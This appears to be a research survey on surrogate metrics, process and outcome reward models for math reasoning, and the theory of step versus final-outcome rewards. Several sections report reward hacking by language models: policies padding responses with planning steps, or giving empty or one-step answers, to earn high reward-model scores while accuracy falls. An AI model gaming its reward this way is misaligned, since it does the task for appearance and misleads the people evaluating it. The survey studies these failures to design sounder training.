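Online platforms are among the few organizations that run so many experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. The platforms' standard problem is to predict, from a week of data, how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users six months later. Participants agreed that long-term effects rarely have the opposite sign to short-term ones. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

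Participants also found it hard to improve on the short-run version of the outcome. This seems to conflict with the result in Riverside, where the average effect so far was nearly double the right answer. The results differ partly because participants mostly judged a measure by whether it led to the same decision as the long-term outcome, and in Riverside the simple forecast had the correct sign from the first quarter. A government comparing a program's benefits with its costs also needs to know the size of the effect.

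The exceptions tend to involve content quality, aggressive charging and prices. Facebook removed several quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Sigerson and colleagues think published work overrepresents reversals because reversals are interesting, but they also say systematic evidence is scarce. Companies usually stop experiments early when the effects are very large, so their long experiments are not a fair sample.

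Most participants expected an index learned from ordinary user records to be biased, because people with more free time are more active both now and later. But two organizations that use such indices found that the indices usually led to the right decision. Participants prefer to learn the index from long experiments when enough are available.

One participant described how a good index can stop working once people try to raise it, which is the same failure as reward hacking in AI agents. Suppose that, in past experiments, changes that brought more users back on day 7 also kept more of them on day 60. A team could then raise its score by sending everyone a notification every seven days. More users would return on day 7, but without whatever had made users stay in the earlier experiments.

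### When the treatment doesn't stop

The index works best for a treatment that has ended by the time researchers measure the early results, because those results can then reflect everything the treatment did. A permanent change to an algorithm keeps affecting users after the measurement. This later exposure affects the outcome directly, bypassing the early results, so surrogacy fails even if the measurements are perfect.

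For example, suppose each month of exposure to a new feature adds 2 points to user activity, and half of any existing gain carries over to the next month. After one month, activity is up by 2 points. An index fitted to records of users who never had the feature predicts that this gain will halve every month, leaving about 0.06 points in month 6. But if the feature stays, the gain in month 6 is about 3.9 points, because five more months of exposure have added to it.

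The index's continuation policy is whatever happened next to the people in the historical data. To estimate the effect of continued treatment instead, an analyst can model how each month's activity depends on treatment and the previous month's activity, then apply the model repeatedly with treatment switched on. Sigerson and colleagues mention this kind of model, a Markov model, as one way to project short-term effects forward. It works if the measured state includes everything about the past that affects later activity, and if the effect of another month of treatment can be learned from the early months. The second condition would fail if users slowly tired of a feature.

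Many long experiments also test a treatment that engineers keep improving during the experiment. The outcome, Y(z₁, z₂, …, z_t), then depends on a sequence of treatments, as in the trials that randomize patients repeatedly. Sigerson and colleagues list inferring the final version's long-term effect from such an experiment as an open problem.

### Using the index to choose who gets a discount

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) used the index to decide which *Boston Globe* subscribers should get discounts meant to keep them from canceling. This is a different problem from estimating an average effect. In August 2018 the newspaper gave 806 digital subscribers, chosen at random from a sample of about 45,000, an eight-week discount from $6.93 to $4.99 a week. Subscribers with a high predicted risk of canceling were more likely to be chosen. The early results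 were six months of revenue and the number of articles each subscriber read in 20 sections of the website, and the goal was revenue over three years.

For this purpose the index can get the size of an effect wrong. Write τ(x) for the true average effect on subscribers with characteristics x and τ_index(x) for the effect according to the index. The best rule without a budget limit is to treat everyone for whom τ(x) is positive, so the index leads to the best rule whenever

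sign τ_index(x) = sign τ(x) for every x

Yang and colleagues call this condition sign preservation. It is weaker than requiring both surrogacy and comparability. For example, an index that halves every effect would satisfy it.

The rule they learned from the index would give the discount to 21% of subscribers. After 18 months they compared it with a rule learned from actual revenue over that period. The two rules agreed on 72% of subscribers, and the index-based rule earned $8 less per subscriber, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. Rules that maximized revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat giving no discounts. A rule based on an index that used only one month of data didn't either, probably because subscribers had not yet faced the return to full price.

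The newspaper used the rule to choose whom to treat in a second experiment on about 95,000 subscribers in 2019, with some added randomness so that it could keep learning. Yang and colleagues estimate that the rules from the two experiments were worth $4–5 million over three years, but this estimate relies on the index's own forecasts. The 18-month check is better evidence, but its interval includes a loss that is large compared with the $40 per subscriber that the index forecast for the first rule over three years.

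### Good predictions and bad choices

An early measure can predict the outcome almost perfectly and still recommend the wrong action for everyone. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, give an example in which A is treatment, X is a background trait that half of people have, and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1:

S = A + αX + error

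Y = −A + αX + error

Treatment raises the surrogate S by 1 and lowers the outcome Y by 1 for every person. If half of the people receive treatment at random, the correlation between S and Y is (α² − 1)/(α² + 5), which is 0.985 when α is 20. S predicts Y very well because the trait accounts for nearly all the variation in both. But a rule that maximizes S would treat everyone, even though the best rule is to treat no one.

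Getting every sign right is not enough when only a limited number of people can be treated. The invented figures below follow another of Xu and colleagues' examples. The two groups are the same size, and the budget covers treatment for half the population.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of treatment on the surrogate | +3 | +5 |
| Effect of treatment on the outcome | +3 | +1 |

Treatment helps both groups on both measures. Using the surrogate to decide who gets treated would direct the money to group 2, which would improve the outcome by an average of 0.5 across the whole population. Spending it on group 1 would improve the outcome by 1.5, and choosing people at random would improve it by 1.0. A developer who can continue only half of an agent's unfinished runs has the same problem and needs a score that ranks the runs by how much they would gain from more work.

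Xu and colleagues therefore judge a surrogate by the results of the rule it produces. If at most a share λ of people can have the treatment, let π_S be the best rule according to the surrogate and π_Y the best rule according to the outcome, each equal to 1 for people it treats and 0 for the rest. The *surrogate regret* is

R(λ) = E[ τ(X) (π_Y(X) − π_S(X)) ]

In the example, this is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. They also measure the surrogate rule's gain over treating nobody, which is 0.5 here, and over choosing at random, which is −0.5.

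They applied these measures to 25 million records from randomized advertising experiments, using either a visit to the advertiser's site or exposure to the advertisement as a surrogate for a purchase. Both surrogates did better than random choice in every analysis, and Xu and colleagues describe the regret as small, at no more than 0.0002 purchases per user. But only 0.23% of users bought anything, so the possible gain was also small. The best rule's gain equals the surrogate rule's gain plus the regret. Choosing by the surrogate lost between about a sixth and a third of the best rule's gain when the advertiser could reach 5% of users, and 7% to 15% when the advertiser could reach 20%.

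## Grading mathematical solutions step by step

Mathematics is convenient for testing step judgments because a language model writes its solution line by line, a program can check the final answer, and a person can point to the first line where the reasoning goes wrong. Researchers could compare *outcome supervision*, which uses only the final answer, with *process supervision*, which uses judgments of the steps. The results that made process supervision popular mostly came from choosing among finished solutions, and training a model to write steps that score higher proved much harder.

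### Right answers from wrong steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. It reports two error rates. The *final-answer error* is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The *reasoning error* is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step, according to human raters.

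In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. A model correctly worked out that he uses 6 a day, but then wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and multiplied 6 by 2 to get 12. The answer is right, so only a person reading the solution would notice the mistake.

The models below all started from the same language model and wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The second column gives the method for picking one of the 96. A majority vote picks the most common answer. An *outcome reward model* predicts whether a solution's final answer is right. A *process reward model* predicts whether the steps so far are right. This one learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake.

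| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

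Rewarding correct final answers produced nearly as many of them as imitating full human solutions, with far less human writing, but it left more faulty reasoning. The reasoning figures are rough because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure is the average of two raters. It would be 7.9% counting only mistakes that both raters saw, and 31.7% counting mistakes that either rater saw.

Imitation counts as process supervision here, but it involves no step judgments. The last two rows compare step judgments with outcome judgments directly, and the difference is small. Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason in the outcome reward model's predictions, which agreed more often with human step labels (85%) than with the final-answer labels the model was trained on (77%). They suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They also warn that this finding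 may not carry over to other tasks, where bad behavior can help produce a good result.

They also trained models on the reward models' scores. For the process version, the model proposed 96 candidates for each step, continued from the one with the highest score, and then learned to imitate the resulting solutions. When it gave a single answer, with no selection afterwards, its error fell from 41.1% to 34.4%. Training with the outcome reward model lowered it more, to 31.2%. Choosing among 96 solutions from the original model brought the error down to 14.1%. Selection produced most of the improvement, but it needs many more solutions per problem.

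### 800,000 human labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tried process supervision at OpenAI on a much larger scale, using harder problems from the MATH dataset. Human labelers read solutions written by a version of GPT-4 and marked each step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct and easy to verify but made no progress, and negative otherwise. For most of the project, labelers stopped at the first negative step. They could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution.

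The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of these solutions were wrong but had scored well with the latest version of the reward model, so each contained a mistake the model had not detected. In a later simulation, choosing solutions like these required about 2.6 times less data than choosing them at random.

The process reward model gives each step i a probability pᵢ of being correct, with neutral steps counted as correct. The score of a whole solution is the probability that every step is correct:

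score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n

Multiplying the step scores slightly favors short solutions. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a solution score of 0.82, and twenty give 0.67. Using the lowest step score instead made little difference to the results.

Lightman and colleagues judged reward models by *best-of-N* selection. A fixed model writes N solutions, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and a program checks its final answer. With 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, the process reward model picked one with a correct answer 78.2% of the time. The outcome reward model scored well below that, only slightly above a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

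These are all results about selection. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions on the scores.

### What counts as an outcome label

The two reward models in that comparison learned from different data. The outcome model's training set was about ten times larger and drawn at random, while the human labels were concentrated on convincing mistakes. For a fairer test, Lightman and colleagues used their large process reward model in place of human labelers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

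- a label for each step, up to the first mistake
- one label for the whole solution, saying whether the large model accepted every step
- one label for the whole solution, saying whether the final answer was right

Step labels gave the best selection at every dataset size. The large model's verdict on the whole solution came second, ahead of checking the final answer.

It is debatable which of the last two is the proper outcome baseline. They differ in how they treat a right answer reached by wrong reasoning. Checking only the final answer marks such a solution as correct, which trains the reward model to accept bad reasoning. Lightman and colleagues prefer grading by the large model as the baseline because they think MATH has unusually many of these cases, but they leave the choice to readers.

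The large model reaches its verdict by judging every step, so the verdict is a step judgment without the location of the mistake. Comparing it with step labels measures the benefit of knowing where the mistake is, and comparing it with the final-answer check measures the harm from rewarding lucky answers. A developer who can check only final answers doesn't know where mistakes are and also rewards lucky answers, so the final-answer check is the more realistic baseline for most purposes.

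Lightman and colleagues think their result differs from the near tie in Uesato and colleagues' experiment because of scale. In Lightman and colleagues' data, a small amount of process supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

### Labels without people

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labelers with repeated attempts. To label a step, a second model, the *completer*, finishes the solution from that step N times, and a program checks the answers. The *soft label* is the share of attempts that reach the correct answer, and the *hard label* is 1 if any attempt does and 0 otherwise.

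The soft label is an estimate of the step's Q-value, with the completer as the continuation policy. Saving an agent's environment and restarting from it can be difficult, but a half-written solution is just text. The hard label discards much of this information. If the step's true chance of success is Q, the hard label is 1 with probability

1 − (1 − Q)^N

With eight attempts, a step with a 50% chance of success nearly always gets a 1, but even a step with a 10% chance gets a 1 more than half the time.

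Wang, Li and colleagues labeled 160 steps by hand to check the method. With four attempts per step, the hard labels matched the human ones 86% of the time. With more attempts they matched less often, because a wrong step had more chances to end in a right answer. The soft labels moved closer to the human ones as attempts increased.

The labels helped with both selecting solutions and training models. Given 256 solutions per problem from the 70-billion-parameter model LLaMA2, a majority vote chose the right answer on 39.4% of MATH test problems, an outcome reward model on 40.4%, and the process reward model on 44.5%. Wang, Li and colleagues also raised the MATH score of a smaller model, Mistral-7B, from 28.6% to 31.3% by training it with an outcome reward model, and to 33.0% by training it with step scores.

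But training Mistral-7B also made the reward model less useful for choosing among its solutions. Before training, the reward model picked correct solutions more often than a majority vote did (37.3% against 35.1%). Afterwards, it picked them slightly less often (41.1% against 42.3%). Wang, Li and colleagues think the reward model was no longer good enough to judge the improved model.

### A correct step may not be a promising one

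Human annotators label whether a step is correct, while a label from repeated attempts estimates the chance that a particular model will succeed from that step. The two labels can disagree because the model may often fail after a correct step or succeed after an incorrect one.

One of Lightman and colleagues' examples is to find the value of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The solution begins with the correct observation that 100° is not a special angle, so the problem will need trigonometric identities. A human labeler should accept this step, but the model that wrote it solves the problem only once in a thousand attempts. If the step barely changes those odds, all eight attempts from it will fail 99% of the time, and the hard label will be 0. In the face mask problem, the sentence about "2 days in a day" is wrong, but the same line already contains the right answer. Almost any attempt from there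 will end in 12, so the automatic label will be 1.

The first disagreement depends on the completer. A stronger one might solve the trigonometry problem often, and then the same step would get a high label. A correctness label doesn't change when the model improves, but a step can be correct without helping to solve the problem. In an early phase of Lightman and colleagues' project, labelers extended solutions one acceptable step at a time and often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made hardly any progress.

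The two kinds of label also produce reward models with different strengths. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models for Alibaba's Qwen team on three kinds of label. They tested how well each model could pick the best of eight solutions, and how well it could find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there was none. The score for the second test is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without errors.

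| Source of step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | Error-finding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Another language model's judgment | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human labelers (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three models rank in opposite order on best-of-8 accuracy and error-finding. The differences in best-of-8 accuracy are small, and a majority vote scored 66.2%, higher than all three models, so that ranking means little by itself. The differences in error-finding are much larger.

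Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps, which became more common as problems got harder. Best-of-N selection counts such a solution as a success, so a reward model that correctly marks it down scores worse. On a set of these solutions, a model trained on human labels found the wrong step 38.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for one trained on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels.

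The kind of label also determines how to combine step scores. Multiplying them makes sense if each score is the probability that one step is correct, but not if each is the chance of eventual success. If a solution's chance of success stays at 50% for ten steps, the product of its scores is only about 0.1%. For models trained on labels from repeated attempts, Zhang and colleagues selected better solutions using the last step's score alone.

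The training data for the best models included a solution only if two sources of labels, repeated attempts and a language model's judgment, agreed on where the first mistake was. This filter removed about 60% of the data. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.6% on best-of-8 and 73.5 on error-finding, higher than any other model in the table on both tests.

### DeepSeek returns to final answers

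The Chinese company DeepSeek, where some of the Math-Shepherd researchers worked, did not use step scores to train its best-known reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that learned mathematics only from rewards for the right final answer and the required format. During training, its accuracy on AIME, a difficult American competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues had used, it reached 95.9% without choosing among many solutions. These results show that a model can learn to reason well without step judgments, but they do not establish that outcome rewards are better, because R1-Zero started from a much stronger model than Lightman and colleagues had.

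DeepSeek gives three reasons for abandoning process reward models:

- It is hard to define what a single step is in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale.
- A learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it to keep up takes computing power and complicates the process.

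DeepSeek adds that these models are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but in its experiments the benefit was small compared with the extra computation. It says its own attempt failed, but doesn't claim that the approach can't work. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how close the attempt came to working.

The third reason applies to any learned score, whether for steps or for outcomes. DeepSeek did use a learned reward model to make R1 more helpful in general conversation, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 updates in the final stage, because using it for longer risked reward hacking. A program that compares an answer with the known solution is harder to fool, but in another group's experiments, such a program accepted some long, repetitive responses as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

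### Training on step scores

That group, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blames much of the reward hacking on how training adds up step scores. Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. They propose using the lowest one instead. If rₜ is the score of step t and the solution has n steps, the credit Gₜ for a step is

sum: Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_n

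minimum: Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, r_n), or 0 if the worst step has already passed

Suppose a correct three-step solution scores 0.9 on each step, and a response with ten steps of sensible planning and no answer scores 0.5 on each. Summing the scores gives 2.7 and 5.0, so training favors the response that never solves the problem. Using each response's lowest score instead gives 0.9 and 0.5, which favors the correct solution. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model with sums, it learned to write planning steps without solving anything, and training collapsed almost at once. With minimums, the model did about as well as one trained on checked final answers, in 30% as many training steps. Their best model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B used step scores plus 10% checked-answer rewards.

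Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, keep the sum but change the step score. Their reward model estimates hₜ, the probability that step t is where the reasoning goes wrong, given that all earlier steps were sound. The reward for the step is log(1 − hₜ), which is never positive, so extra steps can't raise the total. The rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution is right:

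r₁ + r₂ + … + r_n = log[ (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_n) ]

They report that training on this reward did as well as training on checked answers. With earlier kinds of step scores, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

Both formulas prevent a model from raising its score by adding steps, but neither alone prevents it from doing so by leaving steps out, since a shorter response has fewer places to lose points. Cheng and colleagues still had to deal with responses of one step or none when using their method. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) similarly reports that one reward model gave high scores to empty or nonsensical responses, and that training against another produced responses that stopped after one step.

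A reward model that is good at finding errors can still be a bad training target. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues trained a small language model on AIME problems using only step scores. They tried several reward models, including the 7-billion-parameter one that Zhang and colleagues had released. Scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, while accuracy stayed below 4%. A model this small would solve few AIME problems anyway, but it is worrying that its mostly wrong answers earned nearly perfect scores. This can also happen with agents that act in an environment. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the step score kept rising during training after task success had peaked and begun to fall.

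### Where step scores still help

Using a score to select a solution is safer than training on the score, because selection leaves the model unchanged. Suppose that one solution in 10,000 is worthless but gets a very high score. A set of eight solutions will include one of these less than 0.1% of the time, but training on the score can make such solutions the norm. Selection is riskier with a very large number of solutions, since a set of 1,860 will include at least one worthless, high-scoring solution about 17% of the time. Lightman and colleagues saw a mild version of this with their outcome reward model, which did slightly worse on the easiest problems as the number of solutions grew, while their process reward model did not.

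In the 2026 experiments of *Linking Process to Outcome*, scoring each step still helped select correct solutions. A 3-billion-parameter model generated 128 solutions to each of the 500 MATH problems. Majority voting selected a correct answer for 44.8% of the problems, an outcome reward model for 49.2%, an ordinary process reward model for 54.6%, and the paper's new process reward model for 56.6%. At least one of the 128 solutions was correct for 90.2% of the problems, so even the best reward model often selected a wrong solution when a correct one was available.

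A developer can also use step scores to guide a search, extending only the unfinished solutions that score highest. In the same experiments, ordinary process reward models guided the search about as well as outcome reward models (60.1% against 60.7% with one 7-billion-parameter model and the widest search), while the new process reward model reached 64.1%. Scores can also help decide when to give no answer. Uesato and colleagues declined to answer the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, which cut the final-answer error on the rest from 14.1% to 2.7%.

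Process reward models' advantage over outcome reward models in selecting correct solutions may shrink as reward models get better. Zhang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter process reward model picked a right answer from eight solutions 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for an outcome reward model of the same size. But at finding the first wrong step, the process reward model scored 78.3 and the outcome reward model 38.9. Step judgments are therefore most clearly worth the effort when someone needs to know where a solution went wrong.

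## What theory says about step rewards and outcome rewards

DeepSeek trained a strong reasoning model on final answers, while the Math-Shepherd researchers got better results from step scores. Such experiments can't easily separate the value of step feedback from the quality of the particular reward model or training method. Theorists therefore ask how many runs any method would need to find a good policy if it received a reward for every step, and how many if it received only the total reward. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that the two numbers are similar under common assumptions, and suggests that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms. Papers from 2026 prove that the gap can be exponential. The results differ mainly because the papers make different assumptions about what a state is, what a step reward is and how steps combine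 into an outcome.

### Two kinds of coverage

In the main setting of Jia and colleagues, a developer has n logged runs of T steps each and cannot collect more. At step t, the agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ. The state must contain everything about the past that affects what happens next, a condition called the Markov property. Each step earns a reward r(sₜ, aₜ), and the final outcome is the sum of these rewards, which lies between 0 and 1. The logs include the reward for every step under process supervision, but only the sum under outcome supervision.

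A step reward in this sense is a share of the final outcome, not a judgment of whether the step was correct.

Logs can teach a developer about a new policy p only if the old policy m sometimes did the same things. Write d(s, a) for the chance that a policy reaches state s and takes action a there, and d(τ) for the chance that it produces the whole trajectory τ. There are two ways to measure how well m covers p:

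state-action coverage: C_sa = max over s and a of d_p(s, a) / d_m(s, a)

trajectory coverage: C_traj = max over τ of d_p(τ) / d_m(τ)

For both kinds of coverage, lower numbers are better and 1 is the minimum. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent goes left or right at each, and the state is just the step number. The old policy chooses by coin toss, while the new one always goes left. At each step, the new policy goes left with probability 1 and the old one with probability 1/2, so state-action coverage is 2. But the old policy goes left at all 20 steps in only one of every 2²⁰ runs on average, so trajectory coverage is about a million. With 30 steps, trajectory coverage would be about a billion, while state-action coverage would still be 2.

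Someone who sees every step's reward can estimate each one separately, so state-action coverage is enough. By the theorem, learning from totals doesn't require trajectory coverage either, even though each total describes a whole trajectory.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

The method looks for step rewards whose sums match the observed totals R as closely as possible:

r̂ = the r in ℛ that minimizes Σ over runs of [ r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T, a_T) − R ]²

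Here ℛ is a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. Let J(p) be the true expected outcome of policy p, and Ĵ(p) its expected outcome according to r̂. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy p satisfies

|Ĵ(p) − J(p)| ≤ constant × √( T³ · C_sa · log(|ℛ|/δ) / n )

The developer can use r̂ to fill in the missing step rewards in a second batch of logs, then run any method that requires step rewards on those logs. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to state-action coverage whether the logs record step rewards or only totals, but with only totals it is larger by a factor that is a power of T.

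The coin-toss example has about a million possible trajectories, but their totals depend on only 21 numbers: the total for going left at every step, and the change from going right at each of the 20 steps. If the totals contain no noise, 21 well-chosen runs are enough to calculate the total for every trajectory.

The general proof has to rule out errors that cancel in the logs but add up under a new policy. For example, an estimate might be 0.3 too high at one step and 0.3 too low at a later one, so the logged totals still look right. The Markov property keeps such errors from adding up under the new policy. Suppose the old policy often visits a state s. Once a run is at s, what happens next doesn't depend on how it got there. If the accumulated error on reaching s varied from run to run, later errors could not reliably cancel it, and the totals would not fit. So the accumulated error at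 s must be nearly the same number, c(s), for every route to it. The error on a step from s to s′ is then close to c(s′) − c(s), and these differences add up to almost zero along any path, even one that never occurs in the logs. The new policy might still visit states that are rare in the logs, but state-action coverage limits that risk.

In this simple version, the logs must cover every policy that the learning method might choose. A more cautious version evaluates each policy under the least favorable model that still fits the data, and then the logs need to cover only the best policy.

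Two methods that are equivalent "up to polynomial factors" can still need very different numbers of runs. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) consider tasks with T steps, each earning a reward of up to 1. They show that when coverage is good, learning from total rewards takes on the order of T⁴/ε² runs to get within ε of the best policy, and that no method can improve on that rate. They compare this with T³/ε² for step rewards. The difference is a factor of T, so learning a 100-step task from totals could take 100 times as many runs. If each run costs $100, that difference may decide which method to use.

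### Adding up advantages

Jia and colleagues' second result applies when developers can continue a run from any step and see how it ends, as in Math-Shepherd. The developer fixes a policy m to finish the runs, then uses the outcomes to reward p, the policy in training. An obvious reward for each action is its Q-value under m, but its advantage under m is safer. Like a blip or a regret, the advantage measures an action against a baseline.

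The reason is a short calculation. An action's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the average value of the state it leads to, so

A_m(sₜ, aₜ) = E[ rₜ + V_m(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ ] − V_m(sₜ)

Now let p produce a trajectory and add up m's advantages along it. Each value V_m between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel:

E_p[ Σₜ A_m(sₜ, aₜ) ] = E_p[ Σₜ rₜ + V_m(s_T₊₁) − V_m(s₁) ] = J(p) − J(m)

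The last step holds because V_m(s_T₊₁) is 0, since no reward remains after the end, and because V_m(s₁) is m's expected outcome. Kakade and Langford published this result, the *performance difference identity*, in 2002. J(m) doesn't depend on p, so the policy that collects the most total advantage also has the best final outcome, even if m is a poor policy. The calculation also works when the state is the agent's whole history.

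### How Q-values can reward the wrong route

In an example from Jia and colleagues, an agent first goes left or right, then makes a good or a bad move. On the left, the good move earns 1 and the bad move earns 0. On the right, the good move earns 2/3 and the bad move earns 1/2. The policy m goes left and would make the bad move on either side, so it earns 0.

At the start, m's Q-value is 0 for left and 1/2 for right, since m always makes the bad move afterwards. At the second decision, the Q-values equal the rewards. The table adds up both kinds of score for each route.

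| Route | Final outcome | Sum of m's Q-values | Sum of m's advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, good move | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left, bad move | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, good move | 2/3 | 7/6 | 2/3 |
| Right, bad move | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Training on Q-values favors going right, which gives up a third of the best possible outcome. The advantages reproduce the final outcomes exactly, because J(m) is 0.

A Q-value is an advantage plus the value of the current state, so summing Q-values adds Σ V_m(sₜ) to the sum of advantages. This term rewards the agent for passing through states where m would do well. On the right, it adds 1/2. If runs can vary in length, it also rewards the agent for taking extra steps in those states. Ten extra steps in states where m has a 50% chance of success add 5 to the sum, five times the reward for success. Cheng and colleagues' training on summed step scores failed in a similar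 way.

The problem arises only when a developer adds up Q-values as rewards. The developer can still choose between two actions at a single decision by comparing their Q-values.

The guarantee applies only if training credits an action with the advantages of later steps as well as its own. At the start of the example, m's advantage is 0 for left and 1/2 for right. An agent that always takes the action with the highest advantage would go right and earn 2/3, which is better than m but not the best available. When later advantages also count, going left is better because it makes an advantage of 1 available at the next step.

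The identity also assumes exact advantages. If the estimates have mean squared error e over some reference set of steps, Jia and colleagues show that the loss in final outcome is at most 2T√(C·e), plus any shortfall in training. C measures how much more often a step could occur under some policy than in the reference set. C is at least 1, so for a task with T = 100 steps and outcomes between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative unless the root-mean-square error is below 0.005. Estimating a single success rate near 50% that precisely takes about 10,000 continuations. C captures the risk of reward hacking, because training may lead the agent to steps that are rare in the reference set and that the estimates overrate.

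The identity also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Suppose the only reward comes at the end and m fails from every state. Then V_m is zero everywhere and every step before the last has an advantage of zero, so the step rewards are the same as an outcome reward.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Rewarding advantages is a case of *potential-based reward shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) to the reward for each step. If Φ is zero at the end, the additions along any trajectory sum to −Φ(s₁), which is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Setting Φ equal to V_m and averaging over the next state gives m's advantages. The undetectable errors in the proof above, c(s′) − c(s), have the same form, which is why they are harmless.

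In the invented aircraft example, action A reached the milestone 70% of the time and led to success 45% of the time, while action B reached it 50% of the time and led to success 65% of the time. Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for success and a bonus b for the milestone. The average reward is then 0.45 + 0.7b for A and 0.65 + 0.5b for B, so A scores higher when b is greater than 1. If the bonus instead comes from a potential of b after the milestone and zero at the end, the agent gains b on reaching the milestone and loses it when the run finishes, so the averages are 0.45 and 0.65 for any b. Because the bonus arrives early, training may still find good actions sooner.

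### When the state is the whole history

State-action coverage was small in the coin-toss example because a million different trajectories shared the same 20 states. A language agent chooses each action based on everything it has read and done so far. If that history is the state, the final state and action make up the whole trajectory, so the two kinds of coverage are equal. Always going left would then have a state-action coverage of about a million too. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for language models that treat each token as an action, and name robotics as a field where their result is more useful.

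Coverage then depends on how far the new policy moves from the old one. In a 100-step task where the new policy always takes the right action, coverage is 1/0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, if the old policy takes that action 99% of the time at each step. Coverage rises to about 38,000 if the old policy takes it 90% of the time, and to about 10³⁰ at 50%. So the theorem is informative about small improvements to a reliable agent but almost uninformative about large improvements to an unreliable one.

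The theorem still holds in those cases, but the standard guarantees for step rewards contain the same coverage figure. Both sets of guarantees therefore become useless, and comparing them doesn't show which kind of feedback works better. A shorter description of the state can help if it keeps everything that matters for the rest of the task. For a coding agent, this might be the current files and the list of remaining jobs, though an agent that remembers why an earlier attempt failed is using more information than that.

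Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a setting closer to language model training, in which the learner generates new responses and requests rewards for them. Each prompt has exactly one correct response of N tokens. If the base model produces it with probability α, the number of reward checks needed to train on outcomes grows in proportion to 1/α. This is the coverage figure again. A model that is right 90% of the time at each of 100 steps has an α of about 1 in 38,000. For prompts on which the base model is hardly better than random guessing, the number of checks grows exponentially with N, and they prove that in the worst case no other training method avoids this.

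If a checker tests after each token whether the response is correct so far, the number of checks grows only linearly with N. This number also depends on how likely the base model is to produce the right token at each position, which is a much milder requirement than being likely to produce the whole correct response. The proof relies on the strong assumptions that only the model's last layer is trained, a fixed margin separates right tokens from wrong ones, and the checker makes no mistakes. It also assumes a single correct response, which makes outcome rewards look worse than they would on a task with many acceptable solutions.

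### Tasks in which every step must succeed

The equivalence theorem requires the outcome to be a sum. Many agent tasks are closer to a product, because one wrong step ruins the result. Ren and Xie show that learning from logged outcomes can then take on the order of 2^T runs, even when state-action coverage is at most 2 and actions have perfectly predictable effects.

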